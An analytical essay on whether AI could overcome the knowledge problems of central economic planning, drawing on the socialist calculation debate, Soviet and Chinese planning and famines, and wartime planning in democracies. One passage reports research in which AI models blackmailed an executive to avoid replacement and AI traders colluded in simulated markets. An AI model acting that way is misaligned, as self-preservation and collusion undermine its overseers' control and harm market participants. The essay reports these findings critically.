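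### Information and knowledge

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela gave the main academic reply before Sandbu wrote. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), they argue that better computing can't replace competition as a way of finding things out. In the extracts in Conversable Economist, they follow Hayek and call the market "a social learning process". They think Sandbu's kind of socialism repeats Lange's mistake of treating a problem of knowledge as one of computation.

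One argument relies on a distinction between information, which people can state without a market, and knowledge, which arises as people trade. A recipe is information, but nobody knows whether a bakery can make a living from it on a particular street until somebody tries.

Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that computers are still relevant despite the distinction between calculation and discovery. Mises called prices "aids to the mind" that help producers compare methods. If calculation and discovery are as closely connected as the Austrians say, a better aid to calculation should also help people discover things. Dapprich and Greenwood also separate deciding what to make (the demand side) from deciding how to make it (the supply side). Many socialist proposals, like Lange's, keep something like a market for consumer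 goods, so a planner would need AI mainly for the supply side.

This seems right, so "knowledge" is too broad a word to settle the dispute. The critics disagree about which kinds of knowledge AI can't acquire, and some of their objections have held up better than others.

### Skills and judgement

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the most detailed case about tacit knowledge. In its example, a bank manager meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong. She has noticed his posture, the rhythm of his speech and a change since their last meeting, but she couldn't list these clues. The essay acknowledges that people used to say driving also relied on tacit knowledge, an example Polanyi himself used, and that cars now drive themselves. It argues that driving is mostly seeing and moving, while the manager is interpreting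 another person in a setting she has known for years.

The essay adds that a machine can learn only from data that somebody chose to record. A file on the loan may contain the transcript and the accounts but leave out the handshake. This is a serious problem for a ministry that collects forms, but a smaller one for a system that learns from video, which captures the pauses and the handshake whether or not anybody thought they mattered.

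For planning, what matters is whether an AI can lend as well as the bank manager, and it doesn't need her experience to do that. A bank could test this by giving both the same applications and counting how many loans go bad. The essay's stronger point is that a bad loan would damage her reputation. But that concerns her motives more than her knowledge, and it resembles Hayek's complaint about Lange's managers.

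Some people in the AI industry agree with Hayek. DBx (2026) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the AI company Thinking Machines describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and says that a centralised intelligence would have as much trouble collecting it as a planner would. DBx comments that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The comparison is unfair because AI does more than calculate faster. It has learned to drive, for example, which takes tacit skill. Of the limits that critics have set for AI, the one on tacit skill has moved furthest, so opponents of planning should not rely on it.

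### Rare cases and false reports

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object that any summary leaves something out. Engineers train a statistical model to do well on average, so it does worse in unusual situations. Suppose an AI decides on supplies for 1,000 villages and makes mistakes in 1 per cent of the 990 ordinary villages and 60 per cent of the ten unusual ones. It gets about 16 villages wrong in total, an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Officials in the capital would probably be delighted with that rate, even though the AI got six of the ten unusual villages wrong.

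The model may also apply an old rule with high confidence to a strange case, giving no sign that the rule might not fit. An official who meets such a case can rethink what the rule was for. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who found a similar weakness when AI analyses public comments on proposed regulations. It groups common complaints well but is poor at spotting the single letter that raises a problem nobody had considered, which is often the most useful one.

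Markets lose information too. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just reached a better grade, and farmers felt cheated without being able to explain how. A fair comparison would weigh the harm each system does by missing information, and Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to know which does more.

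They also accept a good deal of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case. People in a large organisation often don't know what information it already holds. Papers in a Nebraska field office may be valuable only when combined with figures from Florida and national data in Washington, and language models are very good at combining such information. Streetwise Professor objects that AI can't keep up with events because it is limited to its training data. That objection is out of date, because a model can now read this morning's stock figures regardless of when its training ended.

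AI can't ensure that the figures planners receive are accurate. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate them. Farrell and Shalizi expect the manipulation to continue if leaders switch to reports written by AI, because officials will start writing documents for the AI to find. Some advocates of planning saw this problem early. Cockshott and Cottrell, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, say a planned economy needs incentives that make it "in people's interest to supply accurate information". AI could help by comparing a factory's claims with its electricity use and deliveries, but a manager who knows which records the AI checks can falsify those too.

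Farrell and Shalizi's last objection is that more knowledge cannot settle some choices. During the Second World War, for example, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, which they consider a political choice that no formula can make. Planners can ask an AI to strike a balance, but there is no agreed way to measure whether it struck the right one. Farrell and Shalizi also say that models tend to become incoherent as they reason for longer, which is harder to accept now that AI is solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Their objection about trade-offs would hold however well the models reasoned.

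### Prices that nobody would set

Sandbu wants AI to learn from transactions, but Streetwise Professor points out that if AI allocated everything, those transactions would no longer take place. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, similarly argues that AI models condense patterns in data that markets have produced. It argues that without markets the models would have no data on opportunity costs, meaning what other users would have given for the same resources, because only competitive bidding reveals them. The preprint's analysis of 127 young AI companies concerns which ones survive and doesn't test whether planning could work.

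The objection holds for a planner who only copies market prices. Suppose aluminium gets 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to tin. After seven years its relative price has fallen by more than half, and a planner still using the old prices would waste a lot of tin.

But the claim that only bidding can reveal opportunity costs goes too far. A planner can calculate these costs, as shadow prices, from physical facts about what each method uses and from how shoppers spend their wages. The planner would still lose the bids of rival producers who each believe they know a better use for the same machine, and whose beliefs no engineer has written down.

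Electricity supply shows how a central computer and separate bidders can work together. In much of the United States, power stations send offers to a regional operator and buyers send bids. A program then works out which stations should run, hour by hour and sometimes every five minutes, with different prices in different places. Streetwise Professor, a critic of planning, says that this resembles Lange's scheme in crucial ways. The computer does what Lange's board was meant to do, far faster than Hayek thought possible in 1940. But it depends on offers from companies that lose money if they misjudge their own costs, and it deals with a single product that engineers can measure exactly. The example suggests that AI could do much of the matching of offers to needs, but that a sensible planner would still want people to make the offers.

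### Ideas nobody has tried

The critics' best argument is about knowledge that doesn't exist yet. In *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) argues that Mises and Hayek never explained clearly enough why planning must be impossible in principle, which left room for the claim that AI could plan an economy. His proposed explanation is that a planned economy lacks entrepreneurs.

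The Cosmos Institute gives two examples of what entrepreneurs do. In a story of Kirzner's, a salesman charges the mother of a crying child five dollars for a toy made of marbles in a clear plastic container. She could have made it in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had never thought of using them. The other example is the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys found no demand for a player that couldn't record, and most of the company opposed it, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead. People discovered they wanted one after they had seen it.

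AI looks well suited to the first kind of discovery. A machine that can easily list a thousand things to make from the contents of a kitchen will probably include the marbles. The claim that AI only rearranges what people already know is also no longer convincing. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), an article by a Dutch pension investor who rejects Sandbu's conclusion, grants that AI is solving mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. It was risky for the Cosmos Institute to remark in 2026 that nothing in AI's current trajectory suggests such systems are close.

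Unlike the success of the Walkman, the correctness of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on what people will turn out to like, and anybody with enough skill can check it. An AI might have thought of the Walkman in 1979, but it could not have been sure that people would buy it, and neither could Morita. Somebody had to make thousands of them and put them in shops to find out. In a 2025 experiment that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop, and the model made some very bad decisions and no profit. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AI could do now, but even an excellent shopkeeper has to stock some things that don't sell.

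APG therefore asks who would decide which of an AI's ideas to try and which failures deserve a second chance. In a market, millions of firms, investors and customers decide this separately. Under a plan, one authority would decide, and AI makes this problem worse in a way that its critics have mostly overlooked. A hundred independent investors are much more likely than one ministry to back a strange idea, but they lose most of that advantage if they all consult the same AI with the same data, because they will tend to reach the same answer. This applies both to private investors and to separate funds set up by a planner.

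The Cosmos Institute also warns that an entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses his own money, while a country that abolishes its prices makes an irreversible bet. "Irreversible" is too strong, since the countries of Eastern Europe did return to markets, though with great hardship. A country could also limit the risk by letting AI plan the supply of only a few necessities, as Samothrakis proposed, and comparing the results with those under markets before.

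### Planning around other AIs

AI also makes the economy harder to predict. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, point out that AI systems are becoming economic actors. A planning AI would have to predict what the other AIs will do, while they tried to predict one another and the planner. With 1,000 AIs, there are 999,000 cases of one predicting another, before counting predictions about predictions. Robson and Tosi conclude that the planner's task is impossible.

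They are right that the planner's computing power shouldn't be compared with the economy of 1945, because the economy is acquiring the same machines, but it doesn't follow that planning is impossible. They assume that a planner must model the thoughts of everyone in the world in real time, which no market does either. A planner could ask private AI agents for their offers, as an electricity operator asks generators, or ban the agents altogether. A ban would make the economy easier to predict, but people would lose a tool for noticing the local opportunities that the planner needs them to notice.

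Robson and Tosi also doubt that a planning AI would be neutral. They cite research in which AI traders colluded in simulated stock markets, and tests in which models tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The blackmail tests used contrived situations, so the high rates of blackmail do not predict how a planning system would behave, but they are still a reason for caution about giving one system control of a country's food. Collusion is as much a problem for markets, since firms that use AI to set prices may stop competing.

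### If the planner did know enough

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu asked what would follow if AI could do all the calculation and data collection that markets do. He called this a very big "if", and he doubted that a language model could handle knowledge that never enters statistics. But he thought that even if AI succeeded, the greater danger would remain, because one authority would still hold all the power. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation.

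The example separates what planners know from what they intend, which the calculation debate often confuses. Mises and Hayek mostly assumed that planners meant well and asked whether they could succeed. But better knowledge helps a planner do whatever he wants. A ruler who wants grain, for example, can use AI to find which villages have hidden it.

Much therefore depends on whom the AI serves. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell contrasts two groups who want to bring AI into government. One group, which he says includes DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back American federal agencies, wants officials to carry out the leader's orders exactly. The other wants to free officials to respond to the public and to correct bad orders from above. Farrell suspects that the two groups differ in the same way as Soviet plans to compute everything from Moscow and Stafford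 Beer's work in Chile, which gave factory managers time to solve a problem before their superiors heard of it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example of a café manager shows why the first approach would suit a ruler. While only she knows the neighbourhood, headquarters needs her, so she can bargain. Once an AI has learned what she knows, headquarters can own that knowledge and replace her. In a market economy, she would then have to find another job. Where the state is the only employer, people's knowledge is one of the few things it doesn't already own, and a planner who no longer needed that knowledge would have less reason to treat people well.

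## How dictatorship and planning failure affect each other

People who live under a planner have reasons to hide what they know from him. Their knowledge may be all they have to bargain with, and telling the truth can be dangerous if he can punish them at will. A planner whom nobody can restrain or replace therefore has more trouble getting accurate information, because the people who have it distort it to protect themselves.

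### Factories that hide what they can do

Suppose a factory can make 120 lathes a year, and the ministry has set it a target of 100. The manager gets a bonus of 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 50 more for each lathe above it. If he makes 120, he earns 2,000 roubles this year, but the ministry raises his target to 120. He will then meet it only when nothing goes wrong, say every other year, so he can expect about 500 roubles a year. If he makes 101 instead, he earns 1,050 roubles, his next target is 101, and he can beat it by one again. Over five years he earns 5,250 roubles by holding back and about 4,000 by doing his best. The ministry gets 515 lathes from a factory that could have made 600, and believes the factory is making as many as it can.

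Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the device that lets a wheel turn only one way. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, observed that nearly all economic planners use current performance to help set future targets. In a simple version of his model, the manager earns a bonus *b* for each extra unit, and the ministry raises his next target by a share *s* of whatever he makes above the present one. An extra unit is then worth only

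*b* / (1 + *s*/*r*)

to him, where *r* is the interest rate he uses to compare money now with money later. If *s* is a half and *r* is 10 per cent a year, he keeps a sixth of the bonus, because higher targets later cost him the rest.

A firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) note in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. Once a manager reveals that he can make 120 units, the ministry will want to raise his target. It could promise never to do so after a good year, but nobody can hold an unaccountable government to its word.

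Competition between employers works better than promises at stopping workers from hiding how much they can do. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found strong ratchet effects in experiments where employers did not compete for workers. Competition almost eliminated them, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This makes sense, because a worker who has shown how much she can do can leave if her employer demands more for the same pay. The experiments were very different from a Soviet steelworks, but they suggest that workers who can't leave a sole employer will obey him but also hide what they could achieve.

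### Firms that cannot fail

In 1980, János Kornai, an economist who had watched Hungary's planning system take shape from the inside, identified another problem, the soft budget constraint. A firm has one if the state rescues it whenever it loses money. Its managers then have little reason to save steel or labour, so they ask for as much of both as they can get. Even perfect shadow prices would not help much, because a manager who never has to cover his costs can ignore the prices.

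Planners may rescue failing projects even when they would rather not. Suppose a manager asks for 100 million roubles to build a plant that he says will be worth 130 million. After spending the money, he admits that he needs another 60 million and that the plant will be worth only 90 million. The planner should never have started, but stopping now would save 60 million and lose 90 million, so he pays, as the manager expected.

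In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of research in the Soviet archives, Gregory and Harrison (2005) found this pattern in long weapons projects. They also found support for Kornai's own, more political explanation. In the 1920s the Bolsheviks let industry rely on subsidies and controlled prices because they wanted to build up heavy industry and the army whatever the cost. Gregory and Harrison found no support in the archives for a rival theory that officials created shortages to collect bribes.

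Democracies also have soft budgets, as when governments rescued banks in 2008. But a government that owns every firm must decide what to do about every failing one. It can still punish the people responsible. Soviet officials, for example, demoted managers of weapons laboratories, though they did not close the laboratories for losing money.

### How Stalin's planners worked

Mises, Hayek and Lange pictured a board of experts trying to serve the public, but according to Gregory and Harrison, Stalin's government cared little about calculation. The Soviet leaders had no blueprint and built their system by trial and error, as Gregory writes in *The Dictator's Orders*. In the early 1930s the most comprehensive balances at Gosplan, the state planning commission, covered only thirty raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery. Some Gosplan specialists wanted realistic targets,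 and Stalin purged them in 1929. One planning official said colleagues admitted in the corridors that they would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones.

Officials at every level kept changing the plan. Researchers who searched the ministries' archives found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The others were still marked "draft" or "preliminary". A factory often received its main targets halfway through the period they covered, and worked out its cost targets afterwards. In 1946 the minister for aviation complained that it would be better to have one plan "than to change it twenty times".

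Last-minute changes let people at the top hand out favours. Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory studied requests for lorries and cars from the government's reserve in 1932 and 1933, when vehicles were very scarce. Applicants with political patrons were more likely to succeed. A good economic case made no measurable difference, even when Gosplan had written that the plan depended on granting the request. Selectorate theory would predict this from a ruler who needs loyal supporters more than deliveries.

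Stalin knew that people were deceiving him. He distrusted what ministers told him about their results because he held them responsible for those results. He therefore turned to Gosplan, the state planning agency, whose leaders had to report honestly but didn't have to make the economy succeed. The ministries responded by withholding figures from Gosplan, often on grounds of national security. Nikolai Voznesensky, who led Gosplan in the 1940s, made enemies among the other leaders by doing this job. They persuaded Stalin to distrust him, and Stalin had him shot.

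Fear also sent decisions back up to the top, because officials afraid of being blamed for a mistake referred even small questions to their superiors. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, made between 2,300 and 3,500 recorded decisions a year in the 1930s, some on matters as minor as the price of vegetables in Moscow. Stalin spent 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934. In September 1933 he raged at colleagues for sending him paperwork and told them to decide for themselves. A few weeks later he berated them for not following his distribution of tractors exactly.

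Gregory and Harrison conclude that Hayek was right that the planners could not gather or process the information they needed and could not commit themselves to fixed rules. They also think Stalin's rise fits Hayek's prediction that one person would end up in charge, though that prediction does not explain why his successors went back to sharing power.

Even so, Soviet output doubled between 1928 and 1937, and investment quadrupled. This was partly because planners concentrated on a few priorities, such as heavy industry, and partly because factory managers broke the rules. When official supplies didn't arrive, they traded illegally with other factories, in one case for a suitcase of cigarettes. Ministers expected good managers to find what they needed and didn't always ask how. This decentralised trade made up for some of the planners' ignorance, but the people who did it risked prison.

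### What fear hides from a ruler

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think of him.

Suppose 30 of a ruler's 100 officials secretly oppose him. If they risk little by criticising him, perhaps half of the 30 will speak up. The other 85 officials will praise him, and 70 of them, or 82 per cent, will mean it. If he starts sending critics to prison, all 100 will praise him, and he won't be able to tell from their praise who is loyal. He may then pay people who were already loyal, or punish people more widely to be safe, which makes everyone still more careful about what they say.

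The ruler also hears less about problems that have nothing to do with loyalty. The Hoover Institution summarises a study by Mark Harrison of labour camps after Stalin tightened the secrecy laws in the late 1940s. To do business with suppliers, a camp had to tell them its location, which was a state secret. Camp commanders tried to spread the responsibility and involve their superiors in getting round the rules. The superiors met repeatedly and drafted many solutions, but never adopted one.

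Rulers also need knowledge to punish people effectively. Soviet officials could check that workers were at their machines but had little idea how hard they were trying. In 1947 workers in eight branches of industry illegally left their jobs almost a third of a million times, but the courts convicted fewer than 55,000 of them. The laws on lateness were so strict that workers could become criminals because their bus broke down. If the courts convict diligent workers and miss most of the idle ones, people gain little by working harder and more by covering for one another, as Soviet managers and workers did.

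In Harrison's earlier model, a dictator could keep output high with threats that he had the resources to carry out and that people believed. The archives show that threats also have to reach the right people. By the early 1950s the camps had one guard for every ten prisoners, and the prisoners produced very little. In the late 1940s, camp officials had proposed releasing all but the most dangerous prisoners, but Stalin refused.

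### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

The worst consequences of poor information came in farming. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine, more than in any other famine in history. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise quickly and put farming under collective control. The harvest per person fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, yet officials took a larger share of it than they had the year before.

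Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) show in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that this can't be the whole explanation. After the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,900 for heavy work and healthy children, so millions could starve only if the food was distributed very unevenly. Surprisingly, more people also died during the famine in the regions that grew more food per head.

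Their explanation is that officials set each region's deliveries in advance from old harvest figures and could not adjust them when a harvest failed. They illustrate it with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of grain. Harvests are good four years out of five. The government tries to give everyone the same amount on average, so it always takes 106 tonnes from region A and 29 from region B. (The figures are rounded.)

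| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a good year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year there are 336 tonnes of grain for people who need 300, but the best farming region still goes hungry. If officials had seen the harvest before deciding, they could have taken 88 tonnes from A and 24 from B, leaving each group with 112 tonnes.

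Chinese officials often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so Meng and colleagues used figures at least two years old to estimate the harvest the government would have expected. Where the real harvest fell furthest below that estimate, people kept less food and more of them died. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths to inflexible deliveries. The range is rough because officials falsified harvest figures at the time, so the researchers estimated harvests from weather, soil, land and population. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties, using a 1990 census to see how many people born in each year were still alive.

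This looks like Hayek's knowledge problem, made much worse by politics. Farmers and local leaders under-reported harvests to keep more grain, or exaggerated them to win promotion. Nobody could change a fixed delivery requirement by lying. This solved a problem much like the ratchet effect, but it meant that planners ignored true reports as well as false ones.

Mao also made honest reporting more dangerous. A purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who would have estimated the next harvests. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the other leaders about the Great Leap, and Mao dismissed him. Many leaders blamed any shortage on slack enforcement of collective farming. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the deaths had occurred.

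### Ukraine's famine of 1932–33

Better information would probably have saved fewer people in Ukraine. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed about seven million people, including between 2.6 and 3.9 million in Ukraine, fewer than the five million Acemoglu gave. Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932, and the state took 4.2 million tonnes of the 1932 harvest.

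Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) calculate in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* that this left people in rural Ukraine with half a kilogram of grain a day each, when they needed nearly 0.8. If the state had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everybody in Ukraine would have had 0.79 kilograms. The rest of the Soviet Union could have had about a kilogram per person without any Ukrainian grain.

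Historians disagree about why the state took so much grain. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame the poor harvest and a policy of taking most from the best farmland, and see no particular bias against Ukrainians. Others, including Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum, think Stalin used hunger deliberately against Ukraine, though nobody has found a written order to starve it.

Markevich and colleagues tested these views with figures from nineteen provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Death rates were not clearly related to the size of a province's harvest, but they were much higher where Ukrainians made up more of the population. They estimate that an entirely Ukrainian province would have lost 51 more people per 1,000 in 1933 than a similar province with no Ukrainians, when the normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. Officials also took more grain from provinces with a larger share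 of Ukrainians than from others with similar harvests. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, Ukraine would have had 92 per cent fewer famine deaths.

Nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnic group, so these figures come from comparing places with larger and smaller shares of Ukrainians. Heavily Ukrainian places might have differed in some other way that affected death rates. But the same pattern appeared among districts within a province, and among Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus, which makes bad weather an unlikely explanation.

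Bias in collecting grain doesn't prove that Stalin wanted Ukrainians to die, because he may have wanted above all to break their resistance to collective farming. Qian (2024), *The Causes of High Famine Mortality in Ukraine, 1932-33*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports more deaths where peasants had resisted more strongly, especially in regions with many Ukrainians. But by the winter of 1932 the leaders knew that people were starving. In January 1933 Moscow closed Ukraine's borders to stop peasants from leaving to look for food. The aid it had sent in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

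In China, by contrast, the famine struck the party's own rural supporters and affected ethnic groups about equally, and the leaders eventually sent grain. So the leaders' ignorance explains much more of the Chinese famine than of the Ukrainian one, although Mao had done a lot to keep himself ignorant.

### What failure did to the regimes

Neither famine brought down the government responsible for it. Stalin ruled for another twenty years. In China the party drew on grain reserves, bought food abroad and blamed the weather and corrupt local officials. It kept setting deliveries in much the same way but took a much smaller share of the harvest, between 6 and 19 per cent from 1965 onwards, and China had no more famines.

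The Bolsheviks had already shown that a ruling party could give up a plan without giving up power. Under War Communism, their policy during the civil war, they seized grain and restricted trade in food. Peasants responded by sowing about a third less land than in 1916, and some five million people died in the famine of 1921. As Gregory (2003) recounts in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, Lenin then retreated to a mixed economy, the New Economic Policy. Party rule survived, and eight years later Stalin used it to impose a far more complete system of control. A party that is already a dictatorship can abandon its plans and resume them later, whereas Hayek thought a democratic planner would have to choose between dictatorship and abandoning his plans.

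The later history of five planned economies shows how loosely economic failure and political survival are connected.

| Country | The plan | The rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Broke down between 1985 and 1991 | Lost power in 1991 |
| China | Gave way mostly to markets after 1978 | The same party stayed in power |
| Vietnam | Gave way mostly to markets after 1986 | The same party stayed in power |
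| North Korea | Survived officially, alongside street markets | The same family stayed in power |
| Cuba | Survived, with some private business | The same party outlived Soviet aid by decades |

Even severe economic failure does not always bring down a government. North Korea's survived a famine in the 1990s. Meng and colleagues cite a common belief that the famine killed two to three million people, about a tenth of the population, though some demographers put the toll below one million. The Soviet Union was much richer and had no famine in the 1980s, but its rulers lost power.

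Discipline in the Soviet Union had worn away long before the country collapsed. According to the Independent Institute's review of Gregory's book, the system "came unglued" in Leonid Brezhnev's last years, as officials looked after themselves and only pretended to obey. Mikhail Gorbachev then loosened both political and economic control. Deng Xiaoping in China and the reformers in Vietnam let farmers and traders work for themselves but kept the party's monopoly on power. China's grain harvest rose by a third in six years, and Vietnam, which had been short of rice, was a major exporter by 1989. These gains gave both parties something new to offer their people.

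Changes of leader fit the timing of reform better than economic performance does. Mao died two years before China's reforms began. Le Duan, who had led Vietnam's Communist Party for a quarter of a century, died five months before the congress that adopted reform. Gorbachev took over after three elderly Soviet leaders had died in under three years. In North Korea, power passed to the ruler's son, and in Cuba to the ruler's brother. Five countries are too few to prove anything, and Raúl Castro did allow more private business than Fidel had. Still, a successor who owes his position to his family may find it harder to say that his predecessor was wrong.

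### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake how people behave through one party, an official ideology, police terror and control of the economy. He says one purpose of the economic control is to make people depend on the state for their living.

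Some of these regimes ended in military defeat. Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars, though Hitler's regime is a weaker example of a planned economy because it left most firms in private hands. The Khmer Rouge abolished money in Cambodia and, according to 80,000 Hours, murdered about a quarter of the country's people in four years. They fell when Vietnam invaded.

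The other regimes softened after a leader died, and Caplan argues that this was largely because freer and richer countries existed alongside them. Senior officials travelled abroad, saw how people lived there and stopped believing in their own system. A regime can prevent this by shutting out the world, as North Korea has. But it then learns nothing from other countries and falls behind them, perhaps so far that they could overthrow it at little risk.

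Caplan argues that totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, not because the system didn't work. He writes that these systems "were most stable when their performance was worst", since Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved. Gregory and Harrison think Stalin's successors gave up mass coercion because it had failed. The history of the Soviet camps suggests that both explanations are partly right. Officials had known for years that the camps lost money, and they had a plan for emptying them, but they could do nothing while Stalin lived. Within three months of his death in 1953, his police chief Lavrenty Beria released one and a half million prisoners, 60 per cent of the total.

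A softer regime may still be a tyranny. Caplan considers China after Mao no longer totalitarian, because the party stopped trying to control nearly everything people did. Even so, Chinese citizens could not lawfully replace their rulers. The contrast with richer countries helped to end central planning and much of the terror, but the party stayed in power.

Caplan then considers what could remove these ways out. A single totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours, so it could stagnate safely. A world divided among a few such governments would be nearly as stable. Technology could remove the problem of succession by greatly extending rulers' lives, or by providing brain scans and genetic tests that keep secret doubters out of the party. He thinks surveillance of the public would matter less, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by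 jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He wrote before most of the work on AI that could replace a ruler's helpers.

In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He admits this involves guesswork. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours reports the figure as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is more than he said, and considers that risk much lower. Spread evenly over ten centuries, his estimate comes to about half a per cent per century.

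### Why bad planning need not end a regime

The knowledge problem means that running a whole economy from the centre reduces output, but the ruler need not bear the loss. Suppose a country that would produce 100 with markets produces only 60 under a plan. Its people need 40 to live and work, and the ruler spends 15 on police, soldiers and privileges for his supporters. He still has 5 left over, even though the plan has wasted 40 per cent of what the country could make.

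A ruler also needs to know much less to stay in power than to run an economy well. Gregory and Harrison describe how closely Stalin watched what industrial workers could buy. He took falling productivity as a sign that they were getting too little, and personally ordered more goods for the cities affected. The Politburo wanted investment above almost everything, but cut it in 1933 and 1937. Gregory and Harrison think it feared that poorer workers would slow down, strike or rebel. Planners could tell which cities were becoming dangerous even though they could not have worked out the best use of a tonne of steel. Starving peasants got much less help because they were less of a threat.

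If better planning raised output from 60 to 80 in the same country, the ruler would have 25 to spare instead of 5. He could buy more loyalty, or let people live better so that they had less to complain about. Officials who travelled abroad would see less to envy. Deng and Vietnam's reformers turned to markets because their economies were failing, and a party whose plan worked would have had less reason to. Better planning would feed people better, which matters a great deal, but it would also weaken one of the pressures that have loosened such regimes.

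Dictatorship might stop planning from working well, even with AI, as long as the planner relied on what people told him. Managers will report honestly only if it is safe, so a ruler who wanted accurate figures would have to let people bring him bad news and keep his promises about managers' targets. That would limit his power a little. He could avoid this limit if machines measured harvests and factories directly, because he could then learn the truth without making it safe for anyone to tell him.

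## What the record of countries shows

Stalin and Mao were dictators before they had planned economies, so their rule can't show whether planning would turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Democracies that took control of large parts of their economies are a better test, as are comparisons between many countries.

### Britain and the United States at war

On a single day in May 1940, the British Parliament gave ministers power over every person and all property in the country. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, could order anyone to do any job. From March 1941, workers in essential industries needed an official's permission to leave, and their employers needed it to dismiss them. Officials rationed food and clothes, allotted steel and timber, and closed some factories to free their workers for others. By 1943 the war was taking more than half of national income.

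Civil liberty suffered in wartime Britain. Ministers held well over a thousand people without trial and banned the communist *Daily Worker* for nineteen months, and Parliament postponed the election due in 1940. But MPs forced Neville Chamberlain out as prime minister that year, and in July 1942 they debated a motion of no confidence in his successor, Winston Churchill, and rejected it by 475 votes to 25. In July 1945, with most of the economic controls still in force, the electorate voted Churchill's party out of office.

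Even the government's power over jobs had limits. Strikes were illegal, but about a thousand miners at Betteshanger in Kent walked out in January 1942. The courts jailed three of their leaders and fined the other strikers. The government released the leaders after eleven days, and hardly any of the miners paid their fines.

During the Second World War, the American government controlled materials more than people. The War Production Board stopped the manufacture of private cars in February 1942, and later divided steel, copper and aluminium among the armed forces and other users. Another agency froze most prices and rationed petrol, sugar and meat. At its peak the war took about two-fifths of national output, but Congress never gave Roosevelt the power to conscript workers, which he asked for in 1944, and elections took place on time. The worst abuse was the internment of about 120,000 people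 of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, which had little to do with economic planning.

American price controls ended because people stopped putting up with them. In 1946 farmers kept cattle off the market rather than sell at official prices, and President Truman lifted price controls on meat three weeks before the congressional elections. His party lost both houses anyway, and within days he ended nearly all the other controls on prices and wages.

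Neither country had full central planning. Private owners kept most firms and made profits on government orders, and people spent their wages as they liked within the limits of their ration books. During the war, almost everyone also accepted the same ranking of needs. Hayek said that planners otherwise lack such a ranking, so he made an exception for wars, provided that the controls were temporary. These cases therefore refute only the crude claim that a democracy can never take such powers back.

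### Britain after 1945

The Labour government elected in 1945 wanted to plan in peacetime, when people disagree much more about aims than in war. By 1951 it had nationalised the Bank of England, coal, the railways, electricity, gas and steel. State industries employed over two million people, or about a tenth of the workforce. Ministers kept many wartime controls on imports, building and materials, and from 1946 to 1948 they rationed bread, which the wartime government had never done.

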